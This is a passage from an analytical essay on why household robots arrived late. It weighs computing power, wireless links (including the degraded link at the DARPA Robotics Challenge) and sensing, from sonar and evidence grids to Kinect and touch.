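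But a faster computer would probably have led him to the repairs sooner. He recorded only three full-length runs, and he left many possible improvements untried because each run was so demanding and time was short. When he planned the Cart's successor, he listed "debilitatingly long experimental times" among the main obstacles to further work. A weak computer can therefore hold back a robot both by making it slow and by limiting how many ideas its builders can try. This makes it hard to tell how much of the slow progress before 1990 was due to poor computing and how much to poor methods.

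Early robots also lacked the computing power to map their surroundings in detail. In the 1980s Moravec's group at Carnegie Mellon University divided the floor into a grid of cells and combined many unreliable sensor readings to estimate whether each cell was empty or occupied. By the mid-1990s, when computers reached 100 MIPS, robots in several laboratories could use such maps to find their way around office corridors, the best of them for days before getting lost. A flat map leaves out small obstacles and objects that stick out at other heights, and it is of little use for guiding an arm to a shelf. A three-dimensional map holds about 1,000 times as much information. The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) describes stereo vision, which measures distance by comparing pictures from different positions, as "computationally prohibitive" for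 early robot vehicles.

In 1992 Moravec found ways to make three-dimensional maps with a hundredth of the computation. Computing power per dollar doubled every 18 months in the 1980s, and at that rate the same gain from hardware would have taken about ten years. His program still needed 1,000 MIPS to process one view per second, which was fast enough for a robot moving at a slow walk. The maps depended on both faster computers and better programs.

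### Across the United States on 25 MIPS

In July 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, crossed the United States in a minivan, Navlab V, that steered itself for 2,797 of 2,849 miles. According to Jochem's recollections in *Back to the Future* (Crowe, 2015), the team built the system in about four months for under $20,000, with one portable computer and one colour camera. Moravec put the computer at 25 MIPS, but a year before giving that figure he had cited the Navlab trips as an example of what 100 MIPS could do. His estimates of what robots can do at each computing speed are therefore uncertain by at least a factor of four.

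By these figures, the van's computer was 10 to 17 times as fast as the Cart's, yet the van travelled thousands of times faster. Most of the difference came from the van's easier task. Its program, RALPH, looked for features that run along a road, such as lane markings, oil spots and ruts in snow, and steered along them. It did not have to work out what was on the road, and according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Navlab 5*, the two researchers operated the throttle and brake themselves. Highway engineers had also simplified the task in advance, as factory engineers do for an industrial arm. Later in 1995, according to *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, a German car controlled both its speed and its steering over more than 1,600 kilometres, after new processors gave it about ten times the computing power per chip.

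The methods changed as well as the computers. Pomerleau had previously steered with a neural network called ALVINN, but by late 1994 he thought he could not improve it much further, partly because it took so long to train. He wrote RALPH in a few months, and it quickly matched ALVINN on local roads.

Moravec estimated in 1998 that 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 100 to follow a road and 1,000 for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space. Finding three-dimensional objects in clutter, which is closer to clearing a table, took 10,000. He based the last figure on demonstrations in which a computer running at 10 MIPS picked parts out of a bin in about an hour. The same work would take about four seconds at 10,000 MIPS.

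### Why not use a supercomputer?

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec noted that the Cray-2, one of the fastest supercomputers of the 1980s, could do about a billion computations a second, or 1,000 MIPS. He later thought this speed was enough for a useful mobile robot. Desktop computers reached it more than ten years after the Cray-2 did.

Moravec wrote in 2003 that robotics might have advanced sooner on supercomputers, "but pointlessly". At best the computer could replace a human driver, whose work was worth perhaps $10 an hour, while supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour. A buyer would have had no reason to pay fifty times as much for a worse driver. Weather forecasters and weapons designers got the machines because no number of people could do their calculations by hand.

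This argument is good for products but weaker for research, because an experiment does not have to earn back its hourly cost. If laboratories had learned in 1985 how to use 1,000 MIPS, they could have had their programs ready when the price fell. At the rate prices fell in the 1980s, a fiftyfold difference lasts only eight or nine years. Computer chess developed in roughly this way because companies lent their best machines for the publicity.

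Researchers did put powerful computers on robot vehicles. In 1983 DARPA, the American military's research agency, began a large computing programme that included an autonomous land vehicle. *The Warp machine on Navlab* (Crisman and Webb, 1991) describes how researchers at Carnegie Mellon used Warp, an experimental parallel computer, on a robot vehicle to run programs for following roads and avoiding obstacles. One of these programs descended from some of the earliest work on vehicles that steer by vision. Tech Monitor's *Carnegie Mellon's Weitek-based parallel Warp CPU to go for a drive* reported that Warp had so far travelled at about one mile an hour and would soon steer a van at up to 35. One mile an hour is several hundred times the speed of the Stanford Cart. Extra computing did make driving faster, but these projects served an army that wanted vehicles, and they don't show what a Cray-2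 could have done for a robot arm in a kitchen.

### The forecasts for 2010

In 1999, Moravec predicted that about 1,000 MIPS, which he compared to the brain of a guppy, would guide mobile robots reliably through unfamiliar surroundings, and that such machines were less than a decade away. He also predicted that perhaps by 2010 there would be "universal robots", as big as people and with 5,000 MIPS, like a lizard, that programmers could set to almost any simple chore. Over the years he revised his numbers more than his overall forecast.

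| Year of forecast | Speed for a robot that finds its way around | Speed for a universal robot | When the universal robot would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Not given separately | 1,000 MIPS | 2000 to 2010 |
| 1999 | 1,000 MIPS | 5,000 MIPS | Perhaps by 2010 |
| 2003 | 1,000 MIPS | 10,000 MIPS | Perhaps by 2020 |
| 2008 | 10,000 MIPS | 20,000 MIPS | Perhaps by 2010 |

The last row comes from a revised version of the 1999 article, in which Moravec quadrupled the requirement for the universal robot but kept the original date, which was then two years away. He may have overlooked it, since he had already moved the date to 2020 in 2003. He also changed the weight of the guppy's brain from 0.01 grams in the 2003 article to 0.1 grams in 2008, and raised its rating tenfold to match. He called a personal computer "just a match" for the fish in both years, although computers had become about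 ten times as fast in between.

Computers met the 1999 thresholds on time. In 2008, two years before the deadline, an Apple laptop that cost $1,099 ran at about 10,000 MIPS, twice the speed required for the universal robot and ten times that required for the mobile one. A few high-end desktops reached 50,000 MIPS. Laboratory robots could also carry several computers. If each of the three on HERB 2.0 only matched the 2008 Apple laptop, that robot had about 30,000 MIPS, more than even the revised requirement.

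Moravec's forecast about navigation came partly true. In 2003 he and Scott Friedman founded Seegrid to sell vehicles that navigate with three-dimensional maps, and expected a first product in about a year. The company had sold its first dozen by late 2007. The vehicles pulled loads through warehouses and factories using about 5,000 MIPS, five times the 1999 figure, and somebody first had to lead each one along its route. They were the kind of machine Moravec had forecast, but they arrived later, had narrower uses and needed more computing. Meanwhile, as Moravec pointed out, the Roomba was cleaning floors by moving at random, so the first chore that robots took over in large numbers did not require good maps.

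The universal robot did not come at all.

### Enough computing, or far too little?

By 2010, a lack of computing power may no longer have been the main thing holding household robots back. The recorded mistakes of robots from that time fit this explanation fairly well. When the PR2's software treated two objects standing close together as one, or the mug-clearing arm misread a handle, the computer had finished its calculation but got the wrong answer. The explanation also fits Moravec's expectation that the first universal robots would handle "only contingencies explicitly covered in their application programs", since people would still have had to write those programs however fast the processors were.

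The other reading, which Moravec's own figures support, is that he set the threshold far too low. In 1998 he estimated that finding objects in clutter would take 10,000 MIPS, twice what he allowed the universal robot a year later for all its work. At 5,000 MIPS the bin-picking calculation would take about seven seconds for one look, and a robot clearing a table has to look many times. The 1999 article compared a robot of that speed to a lizard, an animal that cannot do such chores. In it he thought that a robot would need 100,000 MIPS, like a mouse, before people could train it, and 5 million, like a monkey, before it could learn a skill by imitation. If household chores require learning of that kind, the laptop of 2008 was 10 to 500 times too slow.

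Connecting a robot of that period to a much larger computer would have directly tested whether more computing improved its performance. Moravec noted that Virginia Tech built such a computer in 2004 by joining 1,100 Apple machines, at a cost of about $6 million. It did more than 10 trillion operations a second, the speed he had estimated in the mid-1980s for an entire human brain. But he added that such machines were not available for robotics work. A robot connected to one would also have needed a program able to use the speed.

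The second requirement is the more serious one, because how much computing is enough depends on the method, and faster computers can let a previously hopeless method overtake the standard one. Moravec had seen this happen in other fields. At about 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs that learned typefaces from examples did better. Speech recognition had gone the same way, and a 1992 program used statistics from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers.

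The two readings can therefore both be right. The computers of 2010 were probably fast enough for the hand-written programs that robots then ran, but those programs were not good enough for an unprepared home. The same computers may have been much too slow for learning methods such as the neural-network policies of the 2020s. Moravec had proposed a way around part of that problem in 1998. Large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as any a robot could carry, would process the training examples, and each robot would run a copy of the result. A robot built this way can carry a much slower computer, but somebody has to supply the examples.

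## Could pictures be moved fast enough, on the robot and between laboratories?

A robot that relies on a computer elsewhere for its heavy computing has to send that computer its camera pictures, which contain a lot of data. A 640 by 480 colour picture has 307,200 points. At 24 bits a point and 30 pictures a second, a camera produces about 221 megabits (million bits) a second.

A typical wireless network of the late 1990s carried about a hundredth of that. *The application of wireless local area network technology* (Winfield and Holland, 2000) describes a fleet of small wheeled robots with wireless cards of the kind then sold for portable computers, which sent 1 to 2 megabits a second. At 2 megabits a second, one uncompressed colour picture takes 3.7 seconds to arrive, while the camera takes another 110. The paper's early results suggested that a robot could send video over such a link, but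 only at a low frame rate.

Compression closes much of this gap. A program can discard fine detail that people hardly notice and send only what has changed since the last picture. But the robot's computer has to compress the pictures and the machine at the other end has to decompress them, and both steps add delay. If part of the signal is lost, the pictures that depend on it also come out wrong. Some of the discarded detail may also matter to a robot. For example, a program that measures distance by matching patches between two pictures needs faint surface texture, which heavy compression tends to smooth away.

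A slow link matters only if the computer receiving the pictures could process them faster than they arrive. The camera described above produces 9.2 million points a second, so a 1-MIPS computer can spend about a tenth of an instruction on each. Until about 1990, a faster link would mostly have delivered pictures that the computer was too slow to process. A 1,000-MIPS desktop of 1999 could spend about 108 instructions on each point, roughly what Moravec allowed for detecting an edge. By then, a robot whose computer was elsewhere was limited more by the radio than by the processor.

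### Leaving the computer behind

Shakey, the wheeled robot that *Life* magazine had oversold, was an early example of this kind. The Stanford Research Institute worked on it from 1966 to 1972, and *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the main parts of the project's reports. The researchers decided at the start not to build a computer small enough to ride on the robot. They expected the industry to produce one eventually, and in the meantime they would learn to program its "large and cumbersome ancestors", connected to the robot by cable or radio. At first a cable limited how far Shakey could travel. The radio link came late in 1968, according to Engadget (2014). One channel carried commands and sensor readings, and the other carried the television picture. At the computer's end, a converter turned the picture into a grid of up to 240 by 240 points in 32 shades of grey.

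A picture of that size holds 288,000 bits, about a twenty-sixth as many as a modern camera's colour picture. The converter handled one computer word every 1.5 microseconds. Even if each word carried only one point of the picture, the converter would have transferred the whole picture in less than a tenth of a second, so slow transfer does not explain Shakey's limitations.

The researchers had to simplify Shakey's rooms instead. The robot, which had no hands, pushed blocks and wedges painted plain red, grey or white. The floor tiles had no visible markings, and the ceiling lights cast almost no shadows. The researchers had first painted some surfaces black, but the range finder needed more reflected light. Even with these simplifications, they thought their first step towards general vision was "very small indeed".

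Ernst Dickmanns, a German control engineer, put the computers on the vehicle and reduced the work each picture required. His program kept a running estimate of the vehicle's position and speed relative to the road. It predicted what the next picture should show, then used the difference between the prediction and the real picture to correct the estimate. Because the estimate already summed up the earlier pictures, the program needed only the latest one, as Dickmanns and Graefe (1988) explain. Their five-tonne van, VaMoRs, drove itself for more than 20 kilometres at speeds up to 96 kilometres an hour, the van's top speed.

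The pictures now had to cross only a few metres of cable, but the van had to carry the computers and their power supply. Dickmanns (2015) describes industry-standard equipment racks full of processors and a generator that could supply almost ten kilowatts, several times what a household wall socket provides. A robot small enough to fit between a table and a sink could not carry that load.

In the 1990s Masayuki Inaba and colleagues at the University of Tokyo built robots controlled by computers that the robots did not carry. In *A Platform for Robotics Research Based on the Remote-Brained Robot Approach* (2000), Inaba, Kagami and colleagues argue that a robot cannot be agile while it carries a heavy computer. In *Remote-Brained Robots* (1997), Inaba adds that a wireless connection lets researchers use large parallel computers and try out on real robots techniques that they could previously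 test only in simulation. *Vision-equipped apelike robot based on the remote-brained approach* (1995) describes one such robot, which had two arms and two legs and moved using a vision system that it did not carry. The group also split the remote computing between a network of fast processors for reactions and a workstation for choosing actions.

These robots had access to far more computing than they could have carried, but they did not become household helpers. This is weak evidence about housework, because the group was studying how small bodies move.

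James Kuffner, who had worked in the same Tokyo laboratory, revived the idea for the internet. *Cloud-Enabled Humanoid Robots* (Kuffner, 2010) proposed that robots should use the "cloud", meaning large computers reached over the internet. A robot would upload a picture of an object and receive its name, three-dimensional shape and weight, and instructions for grasping it. The robot could then be lighter and cheaper and run longer on its battery, and its owner would never have to upgrade its processor. Kuffner, then at Google, thought the networks were nearly ready. Mobile broadband had gone from 64 kilobits to 150 megabits a second in ten years. Sending one uncompressed colour picture takes almost two minutes at the old speed and a twentieth of a second at the new one.

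### What can wait

Delay matters as well as bandwidth, and for commands it matters more. Commands to a robot are tiny. Winfield and Holland's command for setting the speeds of both wheels was 14 characters long, so even a slow link could carry it.

On their wireless network, a short message took an average of 6 milliseconds to travel to a robot and back. They estimated that a base station could control ten robots at once, sending each a command ten times a second. But they judged this rate too slow for controlling the motors directly, because a robot moving at one metre a second travels ten centimetres between commands. They therefore used the robots' own processors to control the motors, and the radio only for supervision and higher-level instructions.

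A step can tolerate more delay if the world changes little, or predictably, before the correction arrives. A cup standing on a table will still be there in two seconds, so a distant computer has time to recognise it, plan a route to it or decide where it belongs. A cup that slips from the fingers falls about five centimetres in a tenth of a second, so the hand has to react by itself. A distant computer can still handle a moving object if the motion is predictable enough. In May 1993 a robot arm on the Space Shuttle *Columbia* caught an object floating weightless in the cabin, although its controlling computers were on the ground and the signals arrived 5.8 seconds late. This was possible because a floating object drifts so steadily that a program can predict where it will be several seconds later.

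Most of what Kuffner wanted to move to the cloud, such as recognition, maps and difficult planning, can tolerate delay. The rest of the chore has to stay on the robot, but it depends more on touch and joint readings, which are small, than on pictures. A home robot of 2010 could in principle have divided its work this way, but it would also have needed a way to cope when the connection dropped. For that reason, HERB's builders preferred to give HERB three laptops.

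### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

In June 2015 DARPA tested in public how well robots coped with a bad connection. The agency had started the DARPA Robotics Challenge after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 to encourage the development of robots that could work where people could not safely go. Twenty-three teams competed in the finals in Pomona, California, according to *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015). Running on its own battery, each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, complete a surprise task, get past rubble and climb stairs. The surprise task on one of the two days was to move a plug from one socket to another.

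DARPA deliberately degraded the link between robots and their operators so that operators could not steer every movement. IWL, which supplied the equipment for this, gives the details in *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*. During the driving, vehicle exit, door and stairs tasks, a robot could send pictures and laser scans to its operators at a steady 300 megabits a second. During the four tasks inside the mock building, the link opened for one second at a time, with blackouts of up to 30 seconds in between. The blackouts grew shorter during the run and stopped after 45 minutes. A second channel stayed open throughout, but it carried only 9,600 bits a second. The round trip for a test message on this channel took 1.25 seconds according to IWL, and about half a second according to the official account, *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Krotkov and colleagues, 2018).

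A one-second burst on the fast link could carry 40 uncompressed colour pictures, while the slow channel would have needed almost 13 minutes to send one. Even with 30-second blackouts, the fast link averaged nearly 10 megabits a second, about five times the top rate of Winfield and Holland's wireless cards. The waiting was difficult for the operators, who sat about a quarter of a mile away and might see a sharp picture, then nothing for half a minute. Some teams compressed a complete picture and scan enough to send both in a third of a second, and did so three times a second so that at least one set would get through whenever the link opened. Others sent small test messages to find out when the link was open, then used the slow channel to tell the robot to start sending.

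Three teams completed all eight tasks. Scientific American's *Korean Robot Takes Home $2M Prize in DARPA Challenge* gives their times as 44 minutes 28 seconds for South Korea's KAIST, 50:26 for Florida's IHMC Robotics, and 55:15 for Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue. Four more teams completed seven.

Many other robots fell over or got stuck. The Robot Report blamed the degraded link and the lack of a standard way for people and robots to work together. IWL's staff noticed from their control room that the more successful robots tended to use the least data, and took this as a sign that these robots did more on their own. They may be right, but a team in trouble also has more reason to ask for pictures.

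In their own reports, the teams blamed most of their failures on things other than the communications link. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects these reports, and some of the failures happened where the link was good. IHMC's robot fell on the stairs on the first day, partly because of a programming error that the team's careful testing had missed. Tartan Rescue's robot got caught on the car while climbing out. Indoors, KAIST had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with, and a Japanese robot fell after misjudging the height of the ground by four centimetres. All of the top six teams made serious operator errors. A better view might have prevented a few of these mishaps, but it would not have fixed the programming error or the difference in drill bits.

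The link did cause some failures, mostly when it broke down unexpectedly. Atkeson and colleagues lost contact with their robot for at least six minutes in front of the stairs, where the connection should have been good. Tartan Rescue's robot lost contact while driving and crashed the car. Atkeson and colleagues think that both teams could easily have programmed their robots to stop or carry on by themselves. At the earlier trials in 2013, according to Communications of the ACM, the better half of the teams made substantial progress even when the link ran at 100 kilobits a second with a half-second delay.

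The robots balanced by themselves, but in most teams a person had to find the valve or the door handle in the pictures and mark it for the robot. They needed this help even though they had a fast link for half of the tasks and more computing than their robots could carry. Krotkov and colleagues explain that teams could process images on extra "field computers", which stood in for the much better computers that future robots would carry. Atkeson and colleagues admit that many teams were strong in hardware and control but weak in perception, and made up for it by relying too heavily on the operator and the slow channel.

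### Six days, or a parcel

Laboratories also need to send each other pictures if their robots are to learn from one another's practice. An hour of uncompressed video from the camera described above is about 100 gigabytes. Sending it over a line that carries 1.5 megabits a second takes just over six days, assuming that nobody else uses the line and nothing has to be sent twice.

Sending the same hour of video on disks by next-day courier is faster, averaging a little over 9 megabits a second, six times the rate of the line. Copying the files on and off the disks takes extra time, but a second hour of video in the same parcel adds almost no time to the journey. If the hour of video is compressed fiftyfold, sending it over the line takes only about three hours, which a laboratory could do overnight.

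The record of the robot's movements is far smaller than the video. Seven joint angles, measured a hundred times a second and stored as 32-bit numbers, come to 22,400 bits a second, about one ten-thousandth of the rate for uncompressed video. An hour of them crosses the same line in 54 seconds. Laboratories could therefore exchange movement data easily long before they could exchange the pictures, and anyone who wanted the pictures badly enough could have sent them by post. The inconvenience may have discouraged some exchanges, but a week's wait for data cannot explain why household robots arrived decades late. The recipient would also have gained little, because data from one robot was of little use on another.

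### Robots on a cable

Slow transfer of pictures does not seem to have been the main constraint, because robots connected to their computers by cable did not do much better than those that relied on radio. The arms of the 1960s had direct links to their computers and still took hours to move a few blocks. Forty years later, the PR2 carried its computers on board, but its software misjudged objects even after the sensor readings had arrived.

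Robot football is a similar case. In the small-robot class of the first RoboCup tournament, held in Nagoya in 1997, each team used an outside computer to control its robots, with an overhead colour camera that covered the whole pitch. The robots did not have to send any pictures, the computer could be as large as the team liked, and the organisers had made the ball bright orange and the field plain green. Even so, according to Moravec, just finding the ball and pushing it was a major achievement at that tournament.

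A fast link was therefore not enough for a robot to do chores. A fast radio link was not strictly necessary either, because a robot could carry its computer, though this added weight and shortened battery life. The link mattered more when the computer was large. In 1999 Moravec planned a test robot with a laptop on board that would communicate by radio with a 1,000-MIPS desktop, but that year's wireless cards were too slow to send uncompressed video. Slow radio was probably a nuisance for robots of this kind for some years, until faster wireless networks and laptops made it less important.

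Each of the cabled robots was a single machine in a single laboratory, so they don't show whether networks could have pooled recordings from many robots. A learned policy may need far more practice than one robot can record. A thousand hours of uncompressed video would have occupied the 1.5-megabit line for almost 17 years, or about four months with fiftyfold compression. Couriers could have moved the video on disks, but somebody would first have had to collect it, using robots that had owners, operators and tasks to practise. In The Robot Report's *Cloud robotics will lead to general purpose robots, says Toyota's Kuffner* (2016), Kuffner, by then at the Toyota Research Institute, still describes robots learning from one another as something that cloud robotics should make possible.

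Network links can also affect who records practice for robots. The teleoperation system in ISPR's *Open-TeleVision* sends stereo video to an operator's headset and returns the operator's movements 60 times a second. One of its developers, at MIT, used it to control a robot over the internet. With such a system, people in many places can record practice without travelling to one. In 1999 an operator would have had to stand next to the robot, which would have made recording more expensive but still possible.

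## What could a robot see and feel?

Faster computers and networks can only work with what a robot's sensors measure. Until 2010, most laboratories could afford only sensors meant to keep a moving robot from hitting things, which is easier than guiding a hand to a cup.

### Sound, pictures and laser light

The cheapest sensor was the ultrasonic rangefinder, or sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound too high for people to hear and times the echo. Polaroid developed one to focus its cameras and in 1980 sold a kit for experimenters at $150, according to a magazine column reprinted in Micromint's *Polaroid 6500 Series Sonar Ranging Module*. The sonar could measure distances from 41 centimetres to almost 11 metres. Moravec and Elfes (1984), in *High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar*, found an error of about 1 percent.

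Direction was a much bigger problem. The beam was 30 degrees wide, so an echo from three metres away could have come from anywhere on an arc about 1.6 metres long. Smooth surfaces made this worse because they reflect sound as a mirror reflects light. *Mobile Robot Sonar for Target Localization and Classification* lists walls, bookcases, desks and chairs among the things that do this. A pulse that hits one at an angle bounces away and returns late, after hitting something else, or not at all. Sonar also had difficulty in tight spaces. The robot in *Mobile robot navigation in narrow aisles with ultrasonic sensors* had about 14 centimetres to spare on each side, well below the sonar's minimum range.

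Stereo cameras measure direction precisely and can cover a whole scene. But like the Stanford Cart, they depend on matching distinctive patches between pictures, and a plain surface has none. Scanning lasers, which time a narrow pulse of light, don't need such patches, but an ordinary scanner measures only one horizontal slice of the room.

In *Mobile Robot Map Generation by Integrating Omnidirectional Stereo and Laser Range Finder*, Miura, Negishi and Shirai describe a robot at Osaka University with stereo cameras and a laser, each of which failed in places where the other worked. The laser scanned 35 centimetres above the floor, too high to detect a shoe, with an error of up to 5 centimetres. When the robot approached a table, the laser detected only the legs, so its map showed free space under the table top. The cameras detected the table but failed at many points on a nearby door that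 had few visible features. The robot's program therefore treated a spot as blocked if either sensor had clearly found an obstacle there.

Laser scanners fail on some household materials. Light passes through a window, so the scanner measures whatever is behind the glass. A mirror makes the scanner detect a room behind the wall that isn't there, and black surfaces reflect very little light. Yang and Wang (2008), in *Dealing with Laser Scanner Failure*, warned that mirrors and windows were dangerous for robots that had only a laser.

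Lasers were also expensive. The Hokuyo URG-04LX, a small scanner with a range of four metres, cost $2,400, less than half the list price of the popular SICK scanners, according to *Hokuyo URG-04LX Laser Rangefinder* on the robotics blog Hizook. In *A Low-Cost Laser Distance Sensor*, Konolige, Augenbraun and colleagues (2008) called the cost and power consumption of such scanners a "major roadblock" to cheap home robots. They built a compact alternative that was accurate to 3 centimetres at distances of up to 6 metres. A robot vacuum with a laser went on sale two years later, so engineers had removed this obstacle for floor cleaning.

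### How an evidence grid works

In the 1980s, Moravec's group made such poor readings usable with grid maps, also called evidence grids. He and Alberto Elfes tested one version on Neptune, a robot with a ring of 24 Polaroid sensors. Each cell in the grid was 15 centimetres wide, and the program kept two numbers for it, one for the evidence that it was empty and one for the evidence that it was occupied. Both numbers started at 0 and could rise to 1.

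An echo from three metres away means that the wedge between the sensor and the echo is probably empty, and that something stands somewhere on the arc at the far end. For each cell in the wedge, the program combines the old evidence *E* with the new evidence *e* using the formula *E* + *e* − *Ee*. Two readings of 0.5 combine to give 0.75, and a third raises the value to 0.875.

The arc takes an extra step. Suppose it crosses four cells, and the program gives each of them 0.25 because the echo could have come from any one of them. If other readings have already raised the evidence that three of the cells are empty to 0.875, the program multiplies their shares by 1 − 0.875, which leaves about 0.03 each. It then rescales all four shares to add up to 1, because the echo must have come from one of the four cells. The fourth cell now has 0.73. Combining readings from different positions narrows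 down the source of an echo that no single reading could locate.

According to Moravec and Elfes, a few hundred readings and less than a second of computing produced a map of 1,000 square feet that placed objects to within a foot. The robot Neptune crossed their cluttered laboratory using less than a minute of computer time, but their fastest stereo program needed 30 to 60 seconds for every metre. By 1990, robots using the method failed about once every 1,000 metres, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Fast, good 2D navigation (20 MIPS)*.

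The method could cope with many bad readings. Moravec's *2D sonar occupancy grid* (1998) shows a map of an eight-metre stretch of hallway with mirrorlike walls, where more than half of the robot's 624 readings were missing or too long. The map was still good because a learning process had adjusted the weight of each reading to suit that kind of place.

But combining readings helps only if their errors differ. A laser aimed at a window gives the same wrong reading every time, so more readings only strengthen the false evidence that the way is clear. Yang and Wang made use of this error by building one map from a laser and another from sonar, which does detect glass. Their program marked a possible window or mirror wherever the laser map put the chance of an obstacle below 5 percent and the sonar map put it above 95 percent.

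Evidence grids were also too coarse for grasping. Neptune's cells were wider than a cup. Three-dimensional grids were finer, but they were not practical until computers got faster. For *Robot Spatial Perception by Stereoscopic Vision and 3D Evidence Grids* (1996), researchers took 20 pairs of pictures of one end of an office and turned them into a grid of more than four million cells. They judged the result more than good enough for navigation, but only "plausibly adequate" for identifying the shapes of objects bigger than 10 centimetres, which is much larger than a mug's handle.

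### Kinect as a test

A depth camera measures the distance to every point in its picture, many times a second. In early 2010 the SwissRanger SR4000, a model that many academic laboratories used, cost about $9,000, according to Hizook's *Low-Cost Depth Cameras* (2010). A thesis quoted in Image Sensors World's *ToF Cameras Shootout* (2016) found that the SR4000 was also very sensitive to background light. On 4 November 2010, Microsoft began selling Kinect, an accessory that let people play video games without a controller. It projected a pattern of infrared dots into the room and calculated distances from how far each dot had shifted in its camera's picture. Kinect cost $150, according to Microsoft's *Kinect for Robotics*.

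| Sensor | Price when sold | Points in one reading | Points per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaroid sonar kit | $150 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Hokuyo URG-04LX laser scanner | $2,400 | About 750 | 0.3 |
| SwissRanger SR4000 depth camera | About $9,000 | 25,344 | 3 |
| Kinect | $150 | 307,200 | 2,000 |

A laboratory therefore got about 700 times as many points per dollar from Kinect as from the SR4000. Microsoft sold 8 million Kinects in 60 days, according to *Calibration of Kinect for Xbox One*. It had not released software for connecting Kinect to an ordinary computer, so the electronics company Adafruit offered a prize for an open program and doubled it to $2,000 when Microsoft protested, according to Hizook's *Low-Cost Depth Camera Update*. Programmers soon wrote one, and Microsoft released its own software in June 2011. By February 2012, when *Accuracy and Resolution of Kinect Depth Data for Indoor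 Mapping Applications* (Khoshelham and Oude Elberink, 2012) reported a detailed test of Kinect, researchers in several fields were already using it.

Their test found a random error of a few millimetres at close range and about 4 centimetres at five metres. The error grows with the square of the distance. So does the smallest difference in depth that Kinect can register, which by their calibration is about 3 millimetres at one metre and 7 centimetres at five. Smooth, shiny surfaces and strong light left gaps in the data, so a polished pan or a sunlit worktop could be partly missing. Microsoft warned that Kinect could not measure anything closer than 80 centimetres and advised builders to keep their sonar. A robot could measure a cup from across the kitchen, but a Kinect mounted near the hand could no longer measure the cup when the hand was close enough to grasp it.

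Mapping improved quickly. Dieter Fox, who directed Intel's research laboratory in Seattle, had already used a similar sensor to build three-dimensional indoor maps that a viewer could fly through, and Kinect made such maps affordable for almost any group. Detection became easier too, because Microsoft's software found people and tracked 20 of their joints, so robot builders did not have to write code for this. Laboratories could also get the dense point cloud needed for the PR2's method of separating objects from a table top, without buying a PR2.

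Kinect's cheap depth measurements did not lead to reliable handling. In 2015, more than four years after Kinect went on sale, most teams at the DARPA Robotics Challenge still had people mark the door handle or valve for the robot, and no shop sold a robot that could clear a table. If a lack of cheap depth measurements had been the main obstacle to robots doing housework, handling should have improved much more in those years.

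The test is imperfect because Kinect performed badly on shiny things and at close range, both of which matter in a kitchen. It therefore can't show what a perfect depth sensor would have achieved. Kinect also did more to spread dense measurements to other groups than to improve what the best-equipped groups could measure. Willow Garage had already fitted the PR2 with a projector that cast a random pattern onto the scene, giving its stereo cameras something to match even on plain surfaces. Hizook judged the resulting data very high quality, but the PR2's software still merged neighbouring objects.

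### Force and slip

To hold the cup, the robot needs to know its weight and the friction between finger and cup, which a depth camera does not measure. Two fingers that each press with force *N* can hold up a weight of at most 2*μN*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction. A full mug weighs about 5 newtons. If *μ* is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 5 newtons, but if the mug is wet and *μ* falls to 0.2, each needs at least 12.5. That much force could crush a paper cup. A picture may help the robot guess the weight and friction, but if the guess is wrong, the cup slips or buckles.

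People correct such guesses by touch. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba and several factory robots, reviews the evidence in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. He reports that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force.

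Robots before 2015 had very little sense of touch. A PR2 robot's fingertip had about one sensor for every 50 receptors in a human fingertip, but even this crude touch cut its failed lifts from 8 in 68 attempts to 2 in 68. At those rates, a robot clearing 20 objects would fail two or three times on average without touch and less than once with it. With so few failures, luck could explain part of the difference.

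### Can a robot learn dexterity from video?

Companies now disagree about how much touch a robot needs while it learns. Figure plans to teach its humanoid robots new skills from video that people record from their own point of view. Tesla has moved in the same direction, and its workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick things up. Both companies are betting that robots can learn these skills from video of hands if they have enough of it.

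Brooks thinks that learning dexterity without touch data is "probably dumb". He points out that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers had found good ways to capture and prepare each kind of data. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of the sound signal a listener needs. Nobody has an equivalent technology for touch, so there is no way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back. A video of a hand shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed. Brooks expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why its robots don't have legs.

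His most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips are numbed, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long to light it. The videos suggest that losing fingertip touch makes a delicate task much slower but not impossible. They do not show what a person could do by sight alone, because she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand.

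The comparison with speech and images is less convincing. It shows that a robot learning from touch would need well-prepared touch data, but not that every chore requires touch, which has to be settled chore by chore. Some of the best evidence for cameras comes from a critic, Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks whom the essay quotes at length. He describes robots that learn from hundreds of recordings of a person operating them. The operators usually get no sense of touch and no force from the robot's wrist, and Holson estimates from videos that the robots are precise to only 1 to 3 centimetres. Yet they have learned to fold towels and T-shirts, which older methods handled poorly because cloth can bunch up in so many ways. Folding works without touch because a camera can show whether the gripper has hold of the cloth, the hand only needs to open and close, and an error of a centimetre does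 no harm.

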